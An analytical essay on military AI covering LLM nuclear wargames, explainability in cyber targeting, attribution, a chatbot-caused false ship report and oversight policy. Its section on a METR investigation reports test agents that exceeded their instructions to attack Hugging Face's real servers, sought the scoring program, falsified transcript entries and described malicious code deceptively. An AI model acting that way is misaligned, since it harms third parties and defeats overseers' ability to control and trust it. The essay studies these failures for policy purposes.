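A language model used for planning can recommend a response and write a persuasive case for it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested models in invented crises by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as verbal descriptions. To imitate accidents, the simulation replaced 5–15% of nuclear-level actions with more extreme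 ones and told only the side whose action had changed.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A ministry that had tested it only in scenarios without deadlines would have considered it restrained. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase.

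The game's rules probably contributed to the high rates of nuclear use. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, and a large enough lead won the game. The briefings also described one leader as unpredictable, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often these models would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government, but they show that a model can behave cautiously in one setting and very differently in another.

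Earlier studies had similar results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a wargame. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) reports that all five escalated, in some cases to nuclear weapons, and that operators could not reliably predict when. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

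### Whether the models' reasons matched their moves

The models in Payne's study matched their actions to their public signals about 70% of the time, but Gemini did so only 50% of the time. Claude usually did what it had signalled when it took low-level actions, but 60–70% of its more serious actions went beyond its signals. These results are evidence about how the models treated their opponents, but they don't establish whether the models' private reasoning was faithful.

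Payne finds evidence on both sides of that question. In its reasoning, Claude described a limit just short of all-out nuclear war, and it never crossed that limit. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 accurately described how its position was getting worse but kept holding back.

Payne also points out that the models had to write their assessment and forecast before choosing an action, and that the software then gave them this text to use. The reasoning could therefore have influenced the choice, but this doesn't show that it did. The models also had to write a statement reconciling their action with their forecast, so the instructions may have produced some of the apparent consistency. Changing the forecast and running the turn again would be a better test.

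A model could reason sensibly and still forecast badly. Claude once had a large lead on turn 11 of 12. It wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. An officer relying on Claude's assessment would have been warned of the danger but given the wrong forecast. Küsters and Conradie worry about officers working with models in this way because a wrong recommendation can be as fluent and confident as a right one.

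The outcome of a turn could be equally misleading. Payne counts it as a failure of foresight that Gemini predicted a nuclear threat just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. But GPT-5.2 had chosen a "Final Nuclear Warning", and the accident rule had turned this into all-out war, so Gemini's forecast was close to what GPT-5.2 had chosen. In GPT-5.2's other all-out war, its reasoning had described a "controlled" strike on military targets before the accident rule intervened. (Some of Payne's footnotes describe both wars as deliberate choices, but the main text attributes them to accidents.)

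A plan made of limited steps can still be very dangerous. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of going further than intended, ten such actions have a 65% chance of producing at least one accident. A planner needs to know this combined risk as well as the reasons for each step. If an accident does happen, the opponent sees only the result and needs some way to learn that it was unintended.

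### Whether accountable targeting strengthens an alliance

Governments that want allies to fight beside them have a practical reason to explain how they choose targets. An article in War on the Rocks argues that NATO has lasted partly because its members believe that law and independent scrutiny limit their use of force. It notes that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the military could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike can still divide a coalition or end secret peace talks. If no one can follow how software nominated a target, the policy adviser can explain little to an ally who objects.

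Opponents of disclosure argue that it helps the enemy and slows the response. The same article accepts that armies have to match their adversaries' capabilities, and that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. Küsters and Conradie add that a country that limits itself alone puts itself at a disadvantage without gaining the humanitarian or deterrent benefits that would justify it. They think such limits make strategic sense only alongside international commitments that others can verify.

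NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 offers some evidence for both sides. Allied governments reviewed sensitive targets, and France objected to some of them. American commanders complained that this slowed the bombing, but the alliance held together for the whole 78-day campaign. It might have held together without the reviews, and they did not prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

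Disclosing a capability can also weaken deterrence. If an army announces that its software can find missile launchers hidden in forests, the adversary may fear losing its launchers in a surprise attack and plan to fire them sooner. But an army that keeps the capability completely secret can't use it to deter anyone, because adversaries don't know it exists.

An army can make most useful disclosures without revealing its detection methods or pausing during an attack. It can agree on rules with its allies and show them test results in confidence before a crisis. It can also show them the evidence for a planned target, and tell the public after a strike whether AI contributed to it.

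A tamper-evident log could help convince an adversary that a strike was a mistake. On the day of the strike, the government would publish a digital fingerprint of the relevant log entry, with random text added so that nobody could guess the contents. If it later released the entry, anyone could check that officials hadn't written it afterwards. Officials could still have written a false entry on the day, so the adversary would want other evidence too.

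The claim that accountable targeting strengthens an alliance is plausible, but nobody has tested it well. Allies also stay together because they fear the same enemy. The claim supports shared rules and good records more strongly than it supports explaining every calculation inside a model.

### Explainable AI for military cyber operations

Military cyber operations use code to spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems. In *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations*, Maathuis (2022) defines explainable AI for these operations as methods and technologies that "provide reasons and facts" for how an AI system functions, what it decides and what results it produces. The definition doesn't require those reasons to be the ones that led to the output, though Maathuis includes fidelity among the criteria for judging an explanation.

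Suppose software recommends shutting down a server that appears to relay orders to an air-defence unit. During target development, when staff examine and rank possible targets, they need to know where the server is, both physically and on the network, and why the software identified it as a relay. They also need to weigh the benefit of attacking it against the intelligence they would lose, because they can't eavesdrop on a disabled server. Maathuis points out that the explanation remains useful even if they decide not to attack, since it describes the server's weaknesses and connections.

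During capability analysis, staff match the target with a way of attacking it and estimate the harm to civilians. Maathuis wants the software to explain why it rates an attack as proportionate or disproportionate. She suggests using readable models such as decision trees for this, and adding explanations afterwards for neural networks that inspect computer networks. That division is sensible, but the commander still has to weigh the civilian harm herself.

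The proposal is conceptual, and Maathuis reports no experiment testing whether such explanations help cyber staff. She also lists serious obstacles, including scarce data and adversaries who tamper with it. If an enemy altered the training data so that a hospital's server looked like a military relay, a faithful explanation would only describe how the model applied what it had wrongly learned.

### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

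Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study by international lawyers, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction, so merely reading an enemy's email does not qualify. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, caused this kind of damage when it wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site.

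The server is a harder case if it stops working but suffers no physical damage. Most of the manual's experts would count disabling it as an attack if the repair required new physical parts. The ICRC's view is broader and counts an operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict as an attack. Lawyers also disagree about whether data counts as an object, and so about whether deleting civilian records can be an attack.

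Whether a cyber operation counts as an attack matters because the main rules on distinction and proportionality apply to attacks, while the looser duty of constant care covers all military operations. A separate question is whether the operation is an "armed attack" under the UN Charter, which would entitle the victim to use force in self-defence. That depends mostly on the operation's scale and effects.

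Staff have to predict what a cyber operation will do before they know which rules apply. If software makes the prediction, the software influences the legal classification as well as the choice of target. A lawyer would need to know which effects the prediction covered, and especially which ones it left out.

The effects of a cyber operation are hard to predict because they can spread beyond the target. In June 2017 malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House, which blamed the Russian military, put the damage at more than $10 billion. In February 2022 an attack on a satellite network used in Ukraine also cut the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

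If code spreads by itself, a small error in estimating its spread can greatly change the size of the outbreak. If each infected computer infects 0.8 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one computer reaches an average of five in total, or 1/(1 − 0.8). At 0.9, the average total is ten. Above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable computers or someone stops it.

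Planners also rarely know everyone who depends on a system. The hospital may use the air-defence server through a contractor that doesn't appear in any database. An explanation can list the connections the software took into account but not those it has no data on, though a careful analyst may notice that one is missing.

### What attribution needs as evidence

A government that wants to deter or punish cyberattacks has to establish who carried them out. Investigators may trace an attack to particular computers without knowing who was using them, or identify the attackers without knowing whether a state gave them orders. Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its own agencies do, but for what private hackers do mainly if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

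Investigators can use code, servers and the attackers' working hours to connect an attack to a known group. Connecting the group to a government usually takes other intelligence, such as an intercepted message or an informant's report. That intelligence is often too sensitive to publish, so the investigating government may have a strong case that it can't show to anyone else.

Attackers can also plant false clues. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the file matched malware from a North Korean group, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that this part was inconsistent with the rest of the code and concluded that someone had forged it. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

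A model that compared code might have attributed the attack to North Korea. An explanation that highlighted the matching code would have accurately shown the basis for the model's output, but could have misled an official who took the match as proof. It could also have helped a specialist by showing her which code to check for forgery. Relying on several kinds of evidence is safer than relying on one, if an attacker would find it hard to fake them all.

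### Alert triage and agents that act at machine speed

Much defensive cyber work is sorting alerts. Suppose a network records a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and the software has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the missile-warning system. It will catch about ten of the malicious events and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so again only about 1% of the alarms are real.

Analysts can manage this number of alerts. At a minute each, a day's alerts take about 17 hours to check, which three people can share. Explanations can speed up the work. If an analyst can see that the software flagged a login because it came from a new country at three in the morning, the analyst can phone the employee. A missed intrusion may do much more harm than a false alarm, which usually wastes a minute.

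An agent, meaning software that carries out a series of actions towards a goal, leaves people much less time to check explanations before it acts. If it acts once a second, it takes 600 actions in ten minutes, and nobody can read and approve an explanation for each. As with an autonomous weapon, people have to set limits beforehand and review the logs afterwards.

The limits should depend on what damage the agent could do. An army might let the agent disconnect one of the army's own office computers, because staff can reconnect it if the agent was wrong. Disconnecting a computer can be dangerous, though, if an air-defence unit depends on it. The army should require a person's approval before the agent attacks anyone else's machine, because intruders often work through hijacked computers, and an automatic counterattack could disable a hospital that did not know its computers were being used.

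### What logs can establish about an agent's motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the real servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack was not a military operation, but it left an unusually full record. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

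The investigators looked at the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
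| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the system that the agent had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The logs were good evidence of what the agents did, in roughly what order, and what they told each other. They also showed that the agents repeatedly assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents' mistake would have been hard to infer from their actions alone. It explains the effort they put into altering their own records.

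The evidence about motive is weaker. The table classifies what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused their actions. Other AI agents did the classifying, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. The investigators found that these AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. When one agent gave a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, the first AI analyst failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first had, if anything, made it sound too serious.

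The record was also missing some activity, and the agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious tests, but a successful deception might have left no evidence.

Investigators can compare stated motives with conduct. Activity against Hugging Face fell after the attack produced nothing useful about the scoring program, which fits the most common stated motive. But many of the agents also stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, so the fall is weak evidence for that motive. A better test would have been to tell the same model that nobody would read its transcripts and see whether it still joined the attack. METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

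A state attacked by a foreign military's agent would probably have much less to go on. It would see traces on its own computers, but not the agent's reasoning, unless the other government handed over the logs. Even authentic logs would not establish what the agent's operators had wanted, and their instructions would be better evidence. In OpenAI's test, the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness in its assigned target, so the attack on Hugging Face violated them. A government that claimed its agent had also violated its instructions would have to show that the instructions were genuine and that it had not expected the agent to ignore them.

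## The gap between exploratory and high-stakes use

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test, and nobody at OpenAI had decided that its agents should access a real company's servers. Military staff can likewise start depending on software they were only trying out, without any formal decision, for example by pasting a chatbot's answer into a document that other people will act on.

Exploratory use covers trials, drafting, searching and analysis whose output nobody plans to act on without checking it separately. In high-stakes use, the output feeds a decision that may kill people or start or widen a conflict. The same question to the same tool can fall into either category. An analyst is exploring when she asks a chatbot which farm vehicles carry long pipes, so that she knows what to look for in the video of the orchard. If she copies the answer into the target file as evidence that the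 truck isn't a farm vehicle, her use becomes high-stakes.

Rules that allow or ban a tool regardless of how it is used will be either too strict or too loose. A ban on chatbots at a targeting headquarters would stop a lot of harmless drafting, while a general approval would let staff paste a chatbot's answers into their documents as well as use it for searches. Readers also can't tell how an author used the software unless the document includes that information.

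### From trials to wartime use

A few years ago, most descriptions of military AI covered pilot projects and office assistants. Fortune (2024) reported that Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thought generative AI was mostly good as a virtual assistant, and officials insisted it would never replace human analysts. Project Maven had also started small. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson recalls that its founders chose computer vision because they wanted a project that could demonstrate the future of war.

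That picture was already out of date in February 2024, when Maven's software helped identify targets in Iraq and Syria, and by 2026 it was plainly wrong. US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran within about a week, and Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported that the language model Claude had become central to the campaign. According to her figures in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The later rate is one target every 17 seconds, though processing a target does not mean striking it.

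Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI screens data first so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. This is a good argument for the software if commanders spend the saved time on verification. But Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is only one man's experience, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

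For the commanders in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, what matters most is whether the software supports the people carrying out an attack or takes over from them. The targeter's software would count as support no matter how little he checked, so the distinction doesn't separate careful use from careless use.

Some of the weakness in checking predates the software. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

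### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that a chatbot's answer nearly led to an armed boarding. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had AI write this up in the military's usual report format and distributed the report. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered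 the chatbot's role and called off the operation.

All of this rests on CNN's unnamed sources, and the many other articles about the incident repeat the same story, so they don't confirm it. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the most careful count of sources. Four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Pentagon did not comment.

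One source said the report "almost started a war". Boarding a Chinese ship would certainly have caused a diplomatic crisis, though not necessarily a war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and the affair left lasting resentment in China. American intelligence made that mistake without a chatbot, but with one, a single analyst can go from a question to a finished report very quickly.

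The error passed through several steps before anyone found it.

| Step | What happened | What could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest | Reading the manifest, or asking the Pacific branch what it showed |
| Combination | The chatbot merged public information with classified intercepts | A label giving the source and date of each statement |
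| Conclusion | The chatbot misidentified the cargo | A second reader who knew about nuclear materials |
| Formatting | The analyst had AI write up the findings as a standard report | A line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| Circulation | The report reached officials across the military | A rule against releasing such a claim until someone had confirmed it |
| Planning | Aircraft took off and a boarding party got ready | A call to the analyst to ask for the evidence |
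| Final review | Officials examined the intelligence | This check worked |

Nobody has disclosed which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the people planning the boarding. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced its own interpretation.

Which of the earlier checks would have worked depends on how the chatbot went wrong. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes a made-up conclusion. If that account is right, no document would have named a nuclear component, and an analyst who asked for the claim's source would have found nothing. But most accounts describe a misidentified material, which suggests that the manifest listed something real. Some kinds of steel and carbon fibre, for example, are used in uranium centrifuges as well as in ordinary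 products. A source label would then have pointed to a genuine entry and made the mistake look well supported. A reader who knew the material would have been much more likely to catch the mistake.

An explanation from the chatbot would have been a poor substitute for either check. When language models explain their answers, they often leave out what influenced them, and a fluent paragraph about centrifuge parts might have made the analyst more confident.

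The formatting seems to have done the most harm. Chatbots are useful for putting notes into a standard layout, and this probably felt like the least risky part of the job. But readers of a standard report assume that someone has done the usual checking. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The chatbot's answer was exploratory until the analyst released it in that format, which made it high-stakes.

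Claims also tend to get stronger as people pass them on. The original allegation concerned components of a weapons programme, but TechRadar's headline refers to "nuclear arms on board". An intelligence officer who summarises a summary can make the same mistake.

The published accounts don't show whether officers always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship or whether someone merely happened to be curious. If the final review was routine, the last safeguard worked and the incident is partly reassuring; otherwise, the military was lucky. Either way, the check came after aircraft had taken off. One source said that such AI errors were not isolated in the intelligence community, and any that nobody caught would not appear in accounts like these.

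Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have since asked for inspectors general to get unrestricted access to investigate the incident and the Minab strike. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their complaint that agencies had put fast adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. The senators called the ship report only a "potential" AI hallucination (a plausible but false output) because they too were relying on the press.

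### A chatbot for everyone and a label from one agency

It is unknown whether the analyst used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, but the platform makes this kind of use much easier. Hegseth launched it in December 2025 and, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, promised that personnel could use it to do deep research, format documents and analyse video or imagery. The analyst used AI for the first two.

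The Pentagon later said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. If the total was 30 million, the average user entered only about 23, and most prompts were presumably harmless. But if even one in 100,000 led to an unchecked claim in a formal report, there would have been 300 such claims.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's standard disclosure for AI-made intelligence shows that labelling is practical at a large agency. However, Vice Admiral Whitworth described it as a label for products that no human hands had touched. In the ship report, an analyst chose the question, a chatbot identified the cargo, and software wrote up the result. A label for purely machine-made products could have missed this report, and a general note that the author had used AI could have meant only that AI corrected the spelling.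 Readers needed to know that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had confirmed it.

One agency's label also doesn't bind the others. Officials cited by Ynetnews say that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations.

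### What the official rules require

Governments' published general principles are more consistent than these practices. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, followed by NATO in 2021 and Britain in 2022. In January 2023, the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Later that year, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that more than 50 countries have endorsed.

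| Document | Understanding and explanation | Tracing | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles (2020) | Relevant staff need an "appropriate understanding" of the technology | "Transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation | All Pentagon AI |
| NATO strategy (2021) | Applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Part of the same principle, through reviews of methods and sources | AI that NATO and its members use in defence |
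| British principles (2022) | Relevant people must appropriately understand systems and their outputs | No separate principle | All British defence AI |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Technologies and data sources must be "explainable by relevant personnel" | The same people must be able to audit them | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Users need training to understand what a system can and can't do | Defence staff must be able to audit methods, data and documentation | Weapons and decision support |

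The directive has the most explicit requirement for explanation, but it covers weapons, including many that operate too fast for anyone to question them. A chatbot that helps write an intelligence report isn't a weapon, so only the looser requirement for an appropriate understanding applies to it, even though an analyst has time to ask where a claim came from.

The people applying these principles must also decide much of what "appropriate" and "relevant" mean. None of the principles sets an error rate, a minimum review time or a form of record. The analyst's commander could argue that the analyst had an appropriate understanding of chatbots, and an inspector would have no fixed standard to use in disputing that.

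Tracing in these documents mostly concerns how engineers built a system. An army could fully document a chatbot's training and testing without recording that an analyst had used it to identify a cargo.

Scott Sullivan observed in a 2024 article that recent military policies give explainability less attention, but the record only partly supports him. The Political Declaration calls for training and auditable methods instead of explanations, and Britain chose the word "understanding". However, the Pentagon's 2020 principles never included explainability under that name, and the 2023 revision of the 2012 Directive 3000.09 added a requirement for explainable technology. NATO kept its principle of explainability and traceability when it revised its strategy in 2024. Until 2025, the word appeared less often in some new documents, but governments hadn't withdrawn the requirement.

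The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is better evidence for Sullivan. It states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", and it plans for officials to waive internal requirements that delay AI projects, unless a statute imposes them. Schuler reports that the Pentagon has kept its responsible AI principles. But those principles and Directive 3000.09 are policy, not statute, so officials could in theory waive parts of them. Sullivan thought explainability had lost ground because people believed it reduced accuracy, but the 2026 strategy is mainly concerned with speed.

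The Biden administration set more specific rules in October 2024, when it issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI and a framework listing forbidden uses. Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without clearly warning readers that it was. They also could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. In their letter, the senators criticise the Trump administration for revoking the memorandum.

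The rule on warnings is more relevant to the ship incident than anything in the table. It is unclear from public accounts whether the rule was still in force that spring, and the Pentagon could have argued that a report drawing on a real manifest was not based "solely" on AI. Even so, an analyst who had to consider whether the report needed a warning before releasing it might have added one.

Britain has moved towards more detailed rules. In November 2024 its defence ministry issued a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which turns the 2022 principles into duties. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for them, so an investigator at least has someone to question.

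International talks are unlikely to close the gap soon. A group of government experts at the UN in Geneva has worked on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons under a mandate that ends in 2026. The member states of the underlying treaty are due to hold a review conference in November. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text. Its mandate doesn't cover chatbots, or Maven when a person approves each target.

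The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain cover decision support, but their texts are not binding. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the previous text in 2024.

### The case for fast experimentation

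Supporters of the Pentagon's approach reasonably argue that people learn where software fails mainly by using it. An analyst who has seen a chatbot invent a source while she was drafting a memo is more likely to check the sources it gives her later. If only specialists could use these tools, most officers would first encounter them in a war.

Restrictions can also lead people to use worse tools. A clerk who can't get an approved chatbot may use a commercial one on his phone, which leaves the military without a record and may expose secrets. With an official platform, the Pentagon can at least keep logs and block known failures.

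Adversaries aren't waiting either. Schuler cites Anthropic's account of an Iran-linked user who used Claude to build software that tracked American naval forces from public information. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), little of the American government's earlier work on military AI anticipated models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, or that China might be months away from a cheaper equivalent. An army that takes three years to approve a model may be defending its networks with software its opponents stopped using long ago.

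These are good reasons to let many people experiment, but not to relax the checks on work that will be used outside the experiment. An analyst still learns as much about a chatbot's mistakes if a colleague reads the report before its release. The delay would also have done little harm in this case, because a cargo ship takes days to cross a sea.

Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that the technology adds to the pressure on analysts to publish quickly. They also said that younger analysts who grew up with such tools may trust them too readily, but older professionals often say this about new tools, and the officials offered no measurements. The pressure to publish is more worrying, because it suggests that agencies may use any time saved to write more reports instead of doing more checking.

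### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which supplied one of the models the military used most, tried to set limits through its contract. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not want Claude to run fully autonomous weapons before the technology was reliable, or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans. He accepted other lethal military uses. These limits were incompatible with the January strategy, which had called for contracts that allow "any lawful use".

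Manson reports that after talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave military contractors six months to stop working with it, and that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop as well. The military was still using Claude in Iran at the time, and her sources said it was working well. The two sides soon resumed talks, but in May Lyngaas described a continuing legal battle. By September, Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* was calling the ban brief.

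The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting a company decide what an elected government's armed forces may do. A supplier could change its terms during a war, and voters can't remove its executives. Anthropic could reply that it knows its model's weaknesses better than its customers do, and that a seller may refuse to sell a product for a job the product can't do reliably. Gary Corn, the former military lawyer, told Lyngaas that the core of the fight was how fast to "run with scissors".

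Neither side's position would have prevented the incident with the ship. The analyst was probably acting lawfully, and a person formally decided every step, so neither of Anthropic's limits applied. Suppliers also have little power to hold out alone. Engadget lists a reported deal in February for the military to use the Grok model, and agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May.

### What a gate between the two uses would require

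An army could let its staff experiment freely if it controlled when an output starts to count as evidence for a dangerous decision. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), by Emelia Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends that commanders set a clear scope for each decision-support system, train its users thoroughly and watch for biased data and automation bias. These recommendations are a starting point, but an army would have to turn them into conditions that someone can check on a particular day.

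The scope should name a task and the conditions for it. "Intelligence analysis" is too broad. "Finding English and Chinese documents that mention a named ship" is narrow enough to test. Identifying nuclear components would be a separate task that needs its own approval.

Tests have to resemble the real work. Very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so most of a chatbot's alarms could be false even if it judges most manifests correctly, as with missile warnings. Testers would miss this if they used equal numbers of manifests with and without such parts. They should include harmless materials that look suspicious, incomplete manifests and poor translations, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

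Provenance labels must be attached to individual claims, because a banner saying that AI contributed to the document would soon appear on nearly everything and readers would stop noticing it. For the ship, the label "Cargo identified by chatbot from manifest; no human confirmation" would have been enough. Software should add these labels automatically and keep them when someone reformats the report, because a busy author has reason to leave them out.

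A log of the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer and every later edit would have let officials find the chatbot's role as soon as anyone asked, though it wouldn't have prevented the error. It would also let inspectors count how often such claims turn out to be false, including those that never lead to an operation.

Finally, a named person has to approve the move from exploration to action. The approver should not be the report's author, and should have to open the original source and write down why it supports the claim. She also needs the authority and the time to refuse. Her approval does not check the claim if she only confirms that the report is in the right format.

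Requiring several people to approve a decision in turn doesn't necessarily make it much safer. If three people each catch half of the errors independently, one error in eight gets through. But if the second and third approve whatever the first has signed, half of the errors get through, just as if the first had worked alone. A second approver is most useful if she sees the evidence before the conclusion.

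The work would be manageable if the gate applied only to claims that could lead to the use of force. Suppose a command issues 200 reports a day and ten contain such a claim based on AI. Checking those ten for 30 minutes each would take five hours, less than one person's working day. But checking 5,000 target nominations a day for ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours, or over 100 people working eight-hour shifts. An army that won't pay for those people would have to nominate fewer targets.

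Emergencies need an exception, because a commander whose ship is under attack can't wait for a second reader. He could override the gate if the system recorded his name and reason, and if someone reviewed the decision afterwards. The boarding of the Chinese ship would not have qualified, since the planners had time to send up aircraft and prepare a boarding party.
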